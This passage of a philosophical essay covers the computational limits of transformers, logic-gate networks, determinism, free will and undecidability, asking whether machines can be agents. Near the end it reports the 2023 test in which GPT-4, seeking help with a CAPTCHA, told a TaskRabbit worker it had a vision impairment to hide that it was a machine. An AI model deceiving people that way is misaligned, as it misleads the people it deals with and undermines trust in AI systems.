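Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass lies in TC0. They assume that the bits in each number inside the transformer grow in proportion to the logarithm of the input length, which is just enough to identify any position in the text, and that the small networks within each layer use little memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline how such proofs work, which is by building a small circuit for each part of a layer and joining the circuits. The averaging in attention requires the majority gates, and the combined circuit has constant depth because the number of layers is constant. If the number of bits stays constant while the text grows, the problems the transformer can solve in one pass lie in the weaker class AC0.

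Later work made the match closer, which weakens the case for treating neural networks as an exception. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) showed that one can rewrite any such transformer as a formula of first-order logic with an added quantifier meaning "for most positions". In the other direction, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proved that log-precision transformers can solve every problem in TC0 if they receive enough meaningless filler tokens, which give them extra positions to compute in.

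They also limit what a transformer can do in one pass. Most theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If they are right, no transformer can, in one pass, solve every system of linear equations or decide for every grammar and sentence whether the grammar permits the sentence. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limits apply only to exact solutions and to inputs that are "large enough", so a transformer may still solve every case of moderate size that anyone gives it.

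### Intermediate steps

A language model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text and running again on the longer text. It can therefore produce intermediate results, known as a chain of thought, before its answer. This has the same effect as the feedback wire that gave the lamp-seeking robot its memory, because the output of one step becomes an input to the next.

How much the chain adds depends on its length. Let CoT(t(n)) be the class of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate steps on an input of length n, and TIME(t(n)) the class that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps proportional to t(n). Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved, leaving aside logarithmic factors on the right, that:

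TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of n, the steps add little to what a transformer can do. If the number is proportional to n, the transformer can imitate any state machine by writing down the machine's current state after each input symbol. If the number is polynomial in n, it can solve exactly the problems in P. To prove that transformers can do this much, Merrill and Sabharwal assume an idealised kind of attention and a slightly altered form of normalisation, the rescaling of values between layers. They add that running a large transformer so many times would probably be impractical.

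A transformer has no tape, so to imitate a Turing machine it writes a record of every step, including what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol in the current cell, it adds up the moves so far to get the machine's position, then uses attention, which is well suited to such searches, to look up what the machine last wrote there.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that even slightly longer chains of thought make more problems solvable. For every reasonable step limit r(n) of at least n, and every ε greater than 0, some problem is solvable with r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with r(n). For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 steps but not with n.

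These theorems concern what some transformer could do with ideal weights, but trained models might not do it. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied how much trained models depend on their chains. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it. In one task, the model reads a sequence of rearrangements, drawn from the 60 even rearrangements of five objects, and has to name the single rearrangement that results from performing them all in order. If TC0 is weaker than the next class above it, the ceiling of this task is one in 60, the same accuracy as guessing.

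He and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with four layers, on sequences of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after each step solved sequences of every length, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased this chain of results before the answer. Models trained without a chain did well on short sequences and failed on long ones. The researchers also erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceiling for those problems, so the drop doesn't prove that they require serial work. The models may have learned to rely on their chains.

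### A model in a loop with memory and tools

Some theorists have called transformers Turing-complete, meaning that they can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proved this for transformers with a fixed number of weights and fixed precision, provided that the context window is long enough for the task. Cui and colleagues object to how people read such theorems. They argue that a real model has a context window of fixed length, so a proof that lets the window grow with the input describes a family of different models.

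Cui and colleagues argue that the computational power of a deployed system depends heavily on its context manager, the software that decides which tokens the model sees when the text outgrows the window. If the manager keeps replacing old text with a short summary, the system has constant memory and is a state machine. If it stores the whole text, shows the model the beginning, deletes the first token and appends the new one at the end, the memory grows in proportion to the input. More elaborate managers can make the system Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues note that a manager able to run Python programs is enough to do this, whatever the transformer does.

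Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) drew a similar distinction in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. They proved that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. Rounding eventually makes the numbers that encode positions repeat and reduces very small attention weights to zero, so the transformer cannot distinguish all the long inputs that need different answers. Qiao and colleagues then combined such transformers with a memory, simple tools and a loop that calls them repeatedly. They proved that for every Turing machine, some agent of this kind computes the same thing. *Neural Paging* (2026) restates an older theorem that a language model whose external memory grows with the input can also compute anything a Turing machine can.

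A limit on one pass therefore doesn't carry over to a system that makes many passes and keeps records between them. An agent also doesn't need unlimited memory, which no physical machine or animal has. The lamp-seeking robot kept turning the right way in the dark with at most fourteen gates and one stored bit, although it couldn't do unlimited arithmetic. The theorems about transformers concern exact answers to infinitely many questions, while an agent has to respond well enough to the situations it meets.

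### Networks trained as gates

Engineers also train networks built from Boolean operations from the start. In the binarised networks that Courbariaux, Hubara and colleagues described in 2016, every weight and every signal between units is either +1 or −1 when the network runs. Multiplying two such numbers gives +1 if they are equal and −1 if they differ, which a single XNOR gate (XOR followed by NOT) can compute. Each unit then counts the +1s and compares the count with a threshold. These networks misclassified about one picture in ten on CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten categories such as cats and lorries.

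In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2022), Petersen and colleagues did away with weights in the finished network altogether. Each unit has two inputs and must become one of the 16 possible two-input gates. Gradient descent improves a network by many tiny adjustments, and one cannot change an AND gate into an OR gate by a tiny adjustment. The researchers therefore replaced each gate during training with a formula that also accepts values between 0 and 1:

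a AND b → ab

a OR b → a + b − ab

a XOR b → a + b − 2ab

A unit starts as a mixture of all 16 formulas, and training shifts the proportions. If it is 70% AND and 30% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0, its output is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. After training, each unit keeps only the gate with the largest share, which makes the network an ordinary logic circuit.

A circuit of 384,000 gates recognised about 98.5% of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST test. On CIFAR-10, which uses colour photographs, a circuit of five million gates reached only about 62%. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024), Petersen and colleagues reused the same small groups of gates across different parts of the picture and raised accuracy to 86.3% with 61 million gates.

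Researchers have since added memory to these circuits and used them for control. *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) applied the method to translation from English into German. Its circuit scored about 4.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 5.4 for a conventional recurrent network in the same experiment. Both scores are very poor; the first transformer scored 28 on this test in 2017. Results in control have been better. *Differentiable Weightless Controllers* (2025) trained circuits of small truth tables to move simulated bodies, including a humanoid, and the circuits matched conventional networks on four of five tasks.

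Circuits that learn as gates have so far done well at recognising simple pictures and controlling movement, but badly at language. The difficulty is in training them, and a language model trained in the usual way can still be turned into a circuit afterwards. In 2026 the chip company Taalas presented a processor with the eight billion weights of the language model Llama 3.1 8B built permanently into the silicon, so changing them would mean making another chip. A sceptic who exempts neural networks would have to classify this chip as either a neural network or a logic circuit, although it is plainly both.

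### Weights with infinitely many digits

The equivalence so far depends on digital hardware. Someone could object that a network built from continuous physical quantities, as the brain may be, would not consist of bits.

In papers published in the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a recurrent network, one with feedback loops, has in theory the power of a Turing machine if its weights are fractions, and can do more if they can be any real numbers. A real number has infinitely many digits, which can encode the answers to infinitely many questions. In a weight such as 0.0110…, for example, the nth digit could be 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Turing proved that no program can answer this question for every program, but the network could do so by shifting the digits to the left until it reaches the one it needs.

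These answers are already stored in the weight rather than computed by the network, and nobody knows how to produce a component with that exact value. Noise is an even more serious problem, because Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that a network of this kind with realistic noise in its values can reliably do no more than a finite-state machine. If a signal ranges from 0 to 1 and noise can move it by 0.01 either way, two values must differ by more than 0.02 for the network to tell them apart reliably. The signal can then take about 50 usable values, so it carries less than six bits, and the network can't use the later digits of the special weight.

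Qiao and colleagues found something comparable in transformers with unlimited precision. If two texts of length n differ in one token before the last, the outputs of a transformer with L layers differ by at most a constant times:

(ln n)^(L−1) / n

The effect of changing one token on the model's output shrinks towards zero as the text grows. So if the model has to score the right token above the others by some fixed margin, however small, it will fail on long arithmetic problems, where changing one digit changes the answer.

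Analogue hardware may still be faster or use less energy, but noise limits it to computing what digital hardware can already compute. Even if a network could compute more than a Turing machine, that ability alone would not give it goals of its own.

### Which rules the objection is about

At the level of hardware, then, neural networks are no exception. The remaining case for exempting them concerns how the program is organised. Nobody wrote the rule by which a network sorts pictures, and the rule is rarely readable. The essay *Paradigms for computation* suggests that the words "program" and "algorithm" both mislead when a computation is massive, automatically generated and illegible to people. Its author thinks a language model is "more like a massive circuit than a Turing machine" and doubts that anyone will ever understand individual trained networks, though one commenter was less pessimistic.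 What a network has learned can also be less diffuse than people assume. In 2022 researchers changed a small set of weights in the language model GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the change carried over to questions worded quite differently.

An objection to readable, hand-written rules therefore need not apply to a network, even though the network runs on gates that follow fixed rules. Lovelace's remark that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to perform fits a payroll program well but a network badly, because a network's developers often don't know how to do what it does. They did choose the training procedure, but whether that makes the network's goals their own is a separate question. Halpern's objection is to algorithms of every kind, so it applies fully to networks.

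The two levels can even alternate. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that takes the description of a TC0 circuit and an input, and correctly computes the circuit's output. The computer's gates then run a network that itself runs a circuit. Whether the whole system "really" follows logical rules depends on which level is meant.

### The complaint that networks lack symbols

Other critics make the opposite objection, that neural networks are not logical enough. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Their explanation was that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the mind can recombine according to rules. They argued that a network without this structure cannot explain why the two abilities come together,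 while a network with it merely implements a symbolic system, so the theory of the mind is still symbolic.

The dilemma is about explaining human thought. Its second half doesn't limit what networks can do, because a network that implements a symbolic system can do what that system does. Experiments can test the first half. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small artificial languages, each with its own made-up words. It learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did, although it still failed at some kinds of generalisation.

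In an online debate in 2022, a critic of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, revived the argument using the programming language Python. He attributed to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, the remark that the success of machine translation had put the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. The critic took this to mean that human language cannot be a symbolic system, because a network that is not symbolic handles it so well. But networks also write correct Python, so by the same reasoning Python would not be a symbolic system either. Python certainly is one, with an explicit grammar that people wrote down. So we can learn nothing about how people perform a task from a network's success at it.

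That is a fair objection to the inference he attributed to Hinton. But the critic also concluded that there was no good reason to expect general intelligence from deep learning. He argued that networks imitate symbolic systems well where they have many examples to learn from, as with Python, but struggle with planning and creativity, where they lack such examples. His conclusion does not follow from the Python argument. If we can't infer the process behind a task from success at it, the lack of a symbolic process is no evidence that success will stop. A commenter also pointed out that brains consist of neurons, yet can think symbolically. The critic agreed, and granted that artificial networks can also represent symbolic computations. He noted that biological and artificial networks differ in many ways, such as how they learn, but couldn't say which difference matters.

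He offered two sentences as a test: "The dog chased the cat but it got away" and "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell." He had not found a language model that could reliably identify what "it" referred to. Another commenter tried each sentence five times on GPT-3, a leading language model at the time. It answered the cat for the first sentence and the dog for the second, and the commenter counted all ten answers as correct. Ten trials are few, and the cat might have been the one that tripped in the second sentence, but the critic's claim needed more support than he had given it.

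GPT-3 did worse on logic. The critic had given two premises, that the moon consists of green cheese and that cows chew cud, and asked whether they imply the first one. They do, even if the first one is false, but GPT-3 answered that they do not. The commenter tried several other prompts. When given some worked examples and asked to reason step by step, GPT-3 answered correctly slightly less than half the time, sometimes with bad reasoning. The commenter concluded that it understood the pronouns but was guessing about the logic.

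Pronoun tests of this type no longer separate people from machines. The best known is the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Gary Marcus and colleagues, 2022) reports that language models had passed 90% accuracy by 2019, but it does not take this to show that they have common sense. Language models have also become far better at logic puzzles and at writing long programs, two tasks the critic had considered out of reach for networks without symbols.

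GPT-3's mistake about the moon was never a sign of what networks cannot compute. With A for the moon being made of cheese and B for cows chewing cud, the implication is:

NOT (A AND B) OR A

This is 1 in all four rows of its truth table, and three threshold units can compute it. GPT-3 had more than enough units, but its training had not taught it to ignore what it had learned about the moon.

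## Determinism, unpredictability and the need for a start signal

Logic circuits and neural networks can both pursue goals, so a sceptic who denies that they act autonomously needs a reason that applies to both. Determinism is the most general candidate. A system is deterministic if its present state and input allow only one next step, and logic gates appear to work this way.

### The argument about Deep Blue

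Adrian Wyard, in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines*, a short essay on the website Counterbalance, applied this reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that won a chess match against Garry Kasparov in 1997. His argument has four premises:

1. Deep Blue and comparable systems are digital, entirely or at their core.
2. A digital system is fully deterministic.
3. Whatever a deterministic system does, one can reliably trace it afterwards to a source outside the system: the programmer, a stimulus from the environment, or both.
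4. A system whose behaviour always has an outside source has no capacity for agency.

Wyard's conclusion depends on the last premise, which he leaves unstated. He also calls robotic agency "far from a simple issue" because some researchers build robots whose intelligence depends on their bodies and surroundings as well as on computation.

Digital hardware is not always deterministic. Many processors contain a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits, which a program can use to make choices. Deep Blue divided its search among hundreds of chess chips. In a parallel search, a slight difference in when one chip finishes can change what the others examine next, and occasionally which move is chosen. But engineers can remove such effects, and the argument would still apply to the resulting deterministic machine.

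For such a machine, the claim about tracing is correct in one sense. Write s for the machine's state, x for its input and F for the rule its circuits follow:

s₁ = F(s₀, x₀)

s₂ = F(s₁, x₁) = F(F(s₀, x₀), x₁)

One can express every later state of a deterministic machine in terms of its initial state, its rule and its inputs so far, all of which came from outside. But this derivation includes the machine's own steps. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second, and neither its programmers nor Kasparov had worked out what it would reply. To get from Kasparov's move to the reply, one has to repeat the machine's search. The causes began outside the machine, but this doesn't rule out that something inside it did the choosing.

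The unstated premise is harder to defend. If human brains are also deterministic, s₀ could be a fertilised egg and the inputs could be everything that has happened to it since. The premise would then imply that no human has ever been an agent. Anyone who wants to avoid that conclusion must reject the premise or find something in people that the formula leaves out.

### Whether randomness would help

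The formula leaves out chance. If the lamp-seeking robot also had a noise source that reversed one turn in ten, it would no longer be deterministic, but the only effect would be that it found lamps less reliably. Because the noise arises inside the robot, Wyard's test would imply that the wrong turns are the only things the robot does on its own.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) considers a program with an added clause that lets it disregard instructions at random. He argues that the program is still executing its code, and that the will opposed to the instruction belongs to the programmer who wrote the clause. Calderonio is sceptical of machine agency, but people who believe in it can accept this argument. Philosophers call the general difficulty the problem of luck. If nothing about an agent settles which of two things it does, the outcome looks like an accident that happened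 to the agent.

A system can behave somewhat randomly and still be an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) allows an agent to choose partly at random, but not entirely, because goal-directed behaviour needs some structure. Random trials also helped the Boolean network robots find better wiring, though a deterministic program that produces random-looking numbers would usually have worked just as well.

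### Choosing in a deterministic world

Compatibilists reject the unstated premise that choice and free will cannot exist in a deterministic system. Almost 60% of the professional philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. Daniel Dennett, one of the best known, pointed out that a person consists of roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient. If mindless parts do not rule out free will in people, they cannot by themselves rule it out in machines.

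Dennett also proposed a test for agency that ignores what a system is made of. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and goals. If this yields many useful predictions, Dennett counted the system as an intentional system by definition. In some of his writings, he argued that a free choice needs no alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the Church asked him to renounce his views. We regard Luther's refusal as free because it was thoroughly his own.

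List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, builds on Dennett but thinks that free will does require alternatives. In his view Luther could have recanted and was simply not prepared to abandon his values. List says that an entity has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
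- Causal control: its beliefs and desires make the difference to what it does.

A competent adult who signs a contract normally meets all of them, while a sleepwalker does not.

List argues that a deterministic system can still have alternatives, because what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose a machine's circuits always take state 1 to state 3, and state 2 to state 4. Someone who describes the machine as a negotiator might group states 1 and 2 as "considering the offer", and call state 3 "accepts" and state 4 "declines". If we know only that the machine is considering the offer, both outcomes are possible, even though only one is possible given its exact state.

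On List's account, a system has real alternatives only if we need to describe it as choosing in order to explain what it does. List uses this test to answer the objection that the extra possibility only reflects an observer's ignorance. Economists explain what people buy by their options and preferences, and could not do so by listing the states of neurons. The lamp-seeker's behavior, however, is better explained by the detailed description. Someone who overlooks its stored bit will think the robot could turn either way in the dark, but missing that fact does not give the robot free will.

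According to List, when somebody raises an arm to vote yes, the intention to vote yes causally controls the action if the arm would have stayed down without that intention and would still have gone up with it in slightly different circumstances. An exact brain state is too specific to control the action in this sense, since many other brain states would also have raised the arm. By the same reasoning, a goal stored in an AI system controls the system's actions if they change systematically with the goal and no description of individual bits explains them equally well.

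List agrees with Wyard that a simple chess computer has no free will, but not because it is deterministic. His reason is that a fixed function from each position to the next can explain its moves without mentioning choice. He grants in a note that the function may have to mention what the program is maximising, in which case the explanation still involves choice. A language model is also a fixed function, from text to probabilities, so such a description cannot be enough to disqualify a system. In 2024 List required the agential explanation to be "explanatorily indispensable", but by 2025 he asked only for "good explanatory reasons" to give one. The newer requirement is easier to meet, but it may no longer exclude Deep Blue, because anyone playing against it had good reason to assume that it was trying to win.

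Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that some agents built on language models already meet the three conditions. One of his examples is Voyager, a program that uses GPT-4 to play the video game Minecraft. It proposes its next task, writes code to carry it out, checks the result in the game and saves the code that works. His other example is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Martela thinks the only workable way to explain either one is to assume that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He calls this functional free will, which requires neither consciousness nor the power to interrupt physical chains of cause and effect.

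The case for Voyager is much stronger than that for the lamp-seeker. Someone who knows that Voyager is trying to get iron and has no suitable pickaxe can predict that it will make one, whereas a list of GPT-4's weights would be useless for making that prediction. But Martela's claim is about explanation and does not settle whose goals Voyager pursues. Its developers instructed it to discover as many different things as possible.

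### What incompatibilists say

Incompatibilists think that such accounts change the meaning of free will. The best-known argument for incompatibilism is Peter van Inwagen's. If determinism is true, everything a person does follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before that person was born. Nobody has any say over either, so nobody has any say over what follows from them. Describing the person at a coarser level does not affect this argument.

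Derk Pereboom supports the same conclusion with the example of a man who closely resembles a programmed machine. Neuroscientists create the man and arrange for him to reason selfishly, so that he decides to kill someone. He acts on his own desires and responds to reasons, as compatibilists require, but it seems wrong to blame him. Pereboom then changes the story step by step until an ordinary upbringing in a deterministic world has replaced the neuroscientists, and argues that none of the changes makes the man freer. Compatibilists reply either that one of the changes matters or that the original man was responsible.

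Even if the incompatibilists are right, they have not shown that digital machines are special. Pereboom doubts that even people have free will. Libertarians (in the philosophical sense) hold that people sometimes make choices that nothing determined beforehand, but then they must explain why a machine with a source of physical randomness could not do the same. A later post on Computational Complexity, the blog on which Fortnow argued that computers don't want anything, offers an explanation. It attributes free will and desire to something beyond computation, "a 'soul' for the lack of a better name", which works together with the brain. The author can imagine a computer doing the equivalent of a baby's crying, but he cannot imagine it needing to cry. This would exclude machines, but the argument no longer depends on determinism, and the author admits that he cannot prove he has a soul or explain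 how it acts on the brain.

Consciousness raises a similar issue. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites research in which people attributed free will to robots only if they presumed the robots were conscious. These findings suggest List's definition leaves out part of the everyday idea of free will. They are not evidence about determinism, since a deterministic system might or might not be conscious.

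### Questions about programs that no program can answer

Some writers look for autonomy in unpredictability. A deterministic machine can be unpredictable in a strong sense. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever.

To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the checker's answer. If the answer is "stops", the program loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever", the program stops. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no such checker can exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable, because no single method gives the right answer in every case.

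Rice's theorem extends the result to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No method can decide for every program whether it has such a property. For example, to find out whether a program P stops, one could write a new program that runs P without printing anything and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" only if P stops, so a method for predicting whether programs ever print "yes" would solve the halting problem. These theorems only rule out a method that works for all programs, so one may still be able to work out what a particular payroll program will do.

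In *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, Azadi (2025) tries to base autonomy on these results. Azadi calls a system autonomous if it has internal states that do not depend only on its present input, acts in ways that outside stimuli do not fully determine, and exchanges information with its environment. The central claim is that for every such system, some question about its future behaviour is undecidable. To prove this, Azadi matches the states of a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, to states of the agent, and treats the environment as the tape. Deciding whether the agent will ever reach a certain state then means deciding whether an arbitrary program will stop. A further theorem connects undecidability with computational irreducibility, meaning that nobody can predict the system much faster than by running it.

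The proof shows that some systems of this kind can imitate a Turing machine, but not that all can. The lamp-seeker seems to fit the definition, since it senses the lamp, moves around the room, and turns in the dark according to its stored bit alone. But if the lamp stands still and the robot can occupy only a finite number of positions, anyone can answer every question about its future by following it until the whole arrangement repeats. Azadi's theorem about computing power excludes such cases by requiring that the system can achieve arbitrary goals. The theorem about undecidability omits this condition, which no known animal satisfies.

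Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited resources, but real computers have finite memory. A closed system with n bits has at most 2^n states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself, and running it for long enough would show which. For a laptop this would take far longer than the age of the universe, but whether it stops is still decidable. If a brain also has a finite number of distinguishable states, the same applies to it.

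The definition of irreducibility is also mistaken. It requires the shortest program that turns a process's input into its output to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. But the rule of the process is such a program, and its length stays the same however long it runs. One of Azadi's examples is Rule 110, which updates a row of black and white cells using a table of eight entries. A few lines of code can reproduce any stage of it, so no long run meets the definition. This objection does not affect the usual idea of irreducibility, which concerns how long a prediction takes.

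Rule 110 also shows that undecidability is not enough for autonomy. It can simulate any Turing machine, so some questions about it are undecidable, but hardly anyone would call a row of cells an agent. Azadi does not consider computers agents either, and states that AI systems cannot have genuine agency, however complex they are. Azadi takes this claim from the biologist Johannes Jaeger. It does not follow from the theorems, which apply best to programmable computers, at least those with unlimited memory.

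Fortnow, writing on Computational Complexity, starts from the same mathematics and reaches the opposite conclusion. He cites Rice's theorem, and the fact that computer scientists have not proved that P differs from NP, as signs of how much complexity can come from simple instructions. (NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly.) But he does not accept such complexity as evidence of desires. He is right, because a scrambled program that prints random-looking digits has no desires, even if no one can understand it.

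Dennett and List, however, ask whether assuming goals helps to predict a system, so they are not arguing from ignorance, and on their view a predictable system can still be an agent. List's friends can predict what he will order in a bar because they know he dislikes alcohol, but he still chooses the drink. One of Fortnow's readers asked in a comment whether sycophancy and other agent-like behaviour make language models easier to understand from the intentional stance, given that Rice's theorem more or less rules out the detailed physical alternative. The answer depends on how well the predictions succeed, which Fortnow's objection does not settle.

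### Gödel's theorem and human insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1959 that people differ from every machine because they can recognise truths that the machine cannot prove. He relied on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931. For any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a machine could apply, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "these rules do not prove G". Because the rules are consistent, they cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas concluded that a mathematician can see that G is true, and that no machine can therefore accurately model the mathematician. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument and concluded that conscious understanding depends on brain processes that no computer could reproduce.

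The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that if the rules are consistent, G is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To know that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent. There is no reason to think anyone could tell whether a system complicated enough to model a human mind is consistent, and human beliefs may well be inconsistent anyway. The argument also concerns mathematical insight, which most agents, such as a dog looking for its owner, lack.

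### Why agents need to copy information

Penrose connected his non-computable processes with quantum mechanics, and other writers have hoped that quantum events could provide the freedom that deterministic gates lack. Adlam and colleagues ask instead whether a purely quantum system could be an agent. They require an agent to build a model of its world, use it to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions, and be able to perform the best one reliably.

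They illustrate this with someone who is deciding whether to walk to campus. If the walk is worth 5 for the exercise and getting wet costs 10, an 80% chance of rain gives walking an expected value of:

0.8 × (5 − 10) + 0.2 × 5 = −3

To compare this with taking the bus, the person must reuse the same information about the world. This is trivial in a classical computer, where a stored bit can be copied any number of times, but quantum states cannot be copied this way.

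A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩ or in a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where the sizes of α and β determine the chances of finding 0 or 1 when someone measures it. Quantum operations without measurement are linear, which means that they act on each part of a combination separately. So a device that copies |0⟩ to |00⟩ and |1⟩ to |11⟩ turns the combination into:

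α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

Two genuine copies would be:

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are the same only if α or β is 0. No device can therefore make perfect copies of an unknown quantum state, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. This means a purely quantum agent cannot copy unknown states from its surroundings into a model, or copy the model to try out different actions.

Imperfect copying is possible but doesn't help much. Physicists measure the quality of a copy by its fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect copy and averages 1/2 for a random guess. The best device that works equally well on every state makes two copies, each with a fidelity of 5/6, and the fidelity falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. The more options an agent had to consider, the less accurately it would represent each one.

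Adlam and colleagues then suppose that the agent has an unlimited supply of perfect copies. It can then build models and test actions on them, but linearity still prevents it from reliably selecting the best action. In one of their examples, the agent's goal is to have a qubit in state |0⟩, and it can either leave the qubit alone or flip it. The qubit starts with a fidelity of 0.75 to the target state, so the right choice is to leave it alone. The quantum circuit that carries out the deliberation instead applies a mixture of the two actions, and the fidelity drops to about 0.63.

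These difficulties disappear if the agent knows in advance that every state it meets will be exactly |0⟩ or |1⟩. It can then copy perfectly and always choose the best action. Large objects behave approximately like this because constant contact with their surroundings destroys combinations of states, a process called decoherence. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agency requires substantial classical resources, and they emphasise one of these, reliable copying, which digital memory does very well.

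The result causes problems for theories that locate agency in quantum effects. Stuart Hameroff and Penrose propose that conscious experience consists of quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Adlam and colleagues argue that if these quantum processes have no fixed set of states, they cannot copy the information that deliberation requires. If they do have one, they may behave like a classical system, and the quantum effects seem redundant. Robert Kane, a libertarian about free will, thought that quantum randomness might play a role when a person is torn between two options. Adlam and colleagues ask how someone in a quantum combination of intending A and intending B could stop to consider C, since considering C would require a new model of the world. They present this as a challenge to such theories, not a refutation.

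Their result does not rule out hybrid agents with both quantum and classical parts, and it does not show that classical resources are enough for agency. It also depends on a demanding idea of agency. A purely quantum system could still follow a simple rule that requires one calculation and no comparison, and some people would call that a minimal agent.

### The factory and its start button

Calderonio thinks that computers fail to be agents because something outside must activate them. He does not rely on determinism as such. He starts from a 2023 test in which GPT-4 had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. The testers suggested hiring a person through the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Nobody had told it to lie, and Calderonio asks whether the lie was an action of the machine.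 He also asks, "will the machine act without somebody pressing the start button?"

Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory in which a person presses a button at the start of each production cycle. In the first scenario, the robots assemble, paint and test the car as planned, and Calderonio finds it reasonable to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for it. In the second, a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts instead of halting. The finished car works but differs from the design. Calderonio admits that it may be too much to hold the person fully responsible in this case, but he denies that the machines decided to adapt, because they executed a program that provided for such adaptation from the beginning.

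Calderonio then defends the car factory example against several objections. One is that a car factory is too specialised to represent general AI. He answers that a factory able to make any object would still need someone to press the button and specify the object. Another is that people delegate tasks to AI agents. He replies that delegation normally requires the other party to accept, whereas a program cannot refuse activation. Some people also compare AI systems that acquire unexpected abilities to children who outgrow their parents' control. He thinks the comparison fails because children depend less on others as they develop, while a program needs an input however capable it becomes.

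The most important objection is that people respond to outside triggers too. Calderonio answers that a person woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed, and that an organism will do something even without an alarm. An algorithm, he argues, does nothing until something external triggers it, and the factory, once started, can only continue until it has built the car or failed.

Many programs need someone to switch them on once, but not to start each action. A thermostat may run all winter without anybody touching it. A backup program can use the computer's clock to start itself every night, and a program can start other programs, including new copies of itself. An AI agent can run in a loop, repeatedly reading its surroundings, choosing an action and carrying it out, with no fixed stopping point. Calderonio's factory needs someone to press the start button for every car only because he designed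 it that way, and a wire from the end of the production line to the button would remove the need.

Calderonio compares a machine that is switched off with an organism that is already alive. Once both are running, each responds to outside causes and also does things that no immediate trigger accounts for. He could reply that somebody still had to press the button the first time, but the comparison would then have to include how organisms begin. A human embryo can spend years in a freezer and will not develop until a technician thaws it. The adult who grows from it is still an agent, despite that external activation.

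List considers the same issue for systems that act only when prompted. He suggests that such a system may have agency during its active phases and lie dormant between them, somewhat like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody defined in advance. In his view, a system's capacity to take the initiative is a matter of degree and depends on how complex, flexible and long-term its objectives are.

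Calderonio's remark about staying in bed contains a better argument, which is that a person can refuse a request or give up one purpose for another, while the factory has to keep building the car. But engineers can write programs that refuse instructions or abandon tasks, and many AI systems already refuse some requests. Calderonio answers that such a refusal only applies the programmers' criteria. Even if he is right, his objection concerns where a system's goals come from, and it would apply equally to a machine that had always been running. He also does not need to deny that machines are agents to reach his conclusion about responsibility, because we can blame a commander for sending out a weapon whether or not the weapon is an agent.

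## Whose goals a trained system pursues

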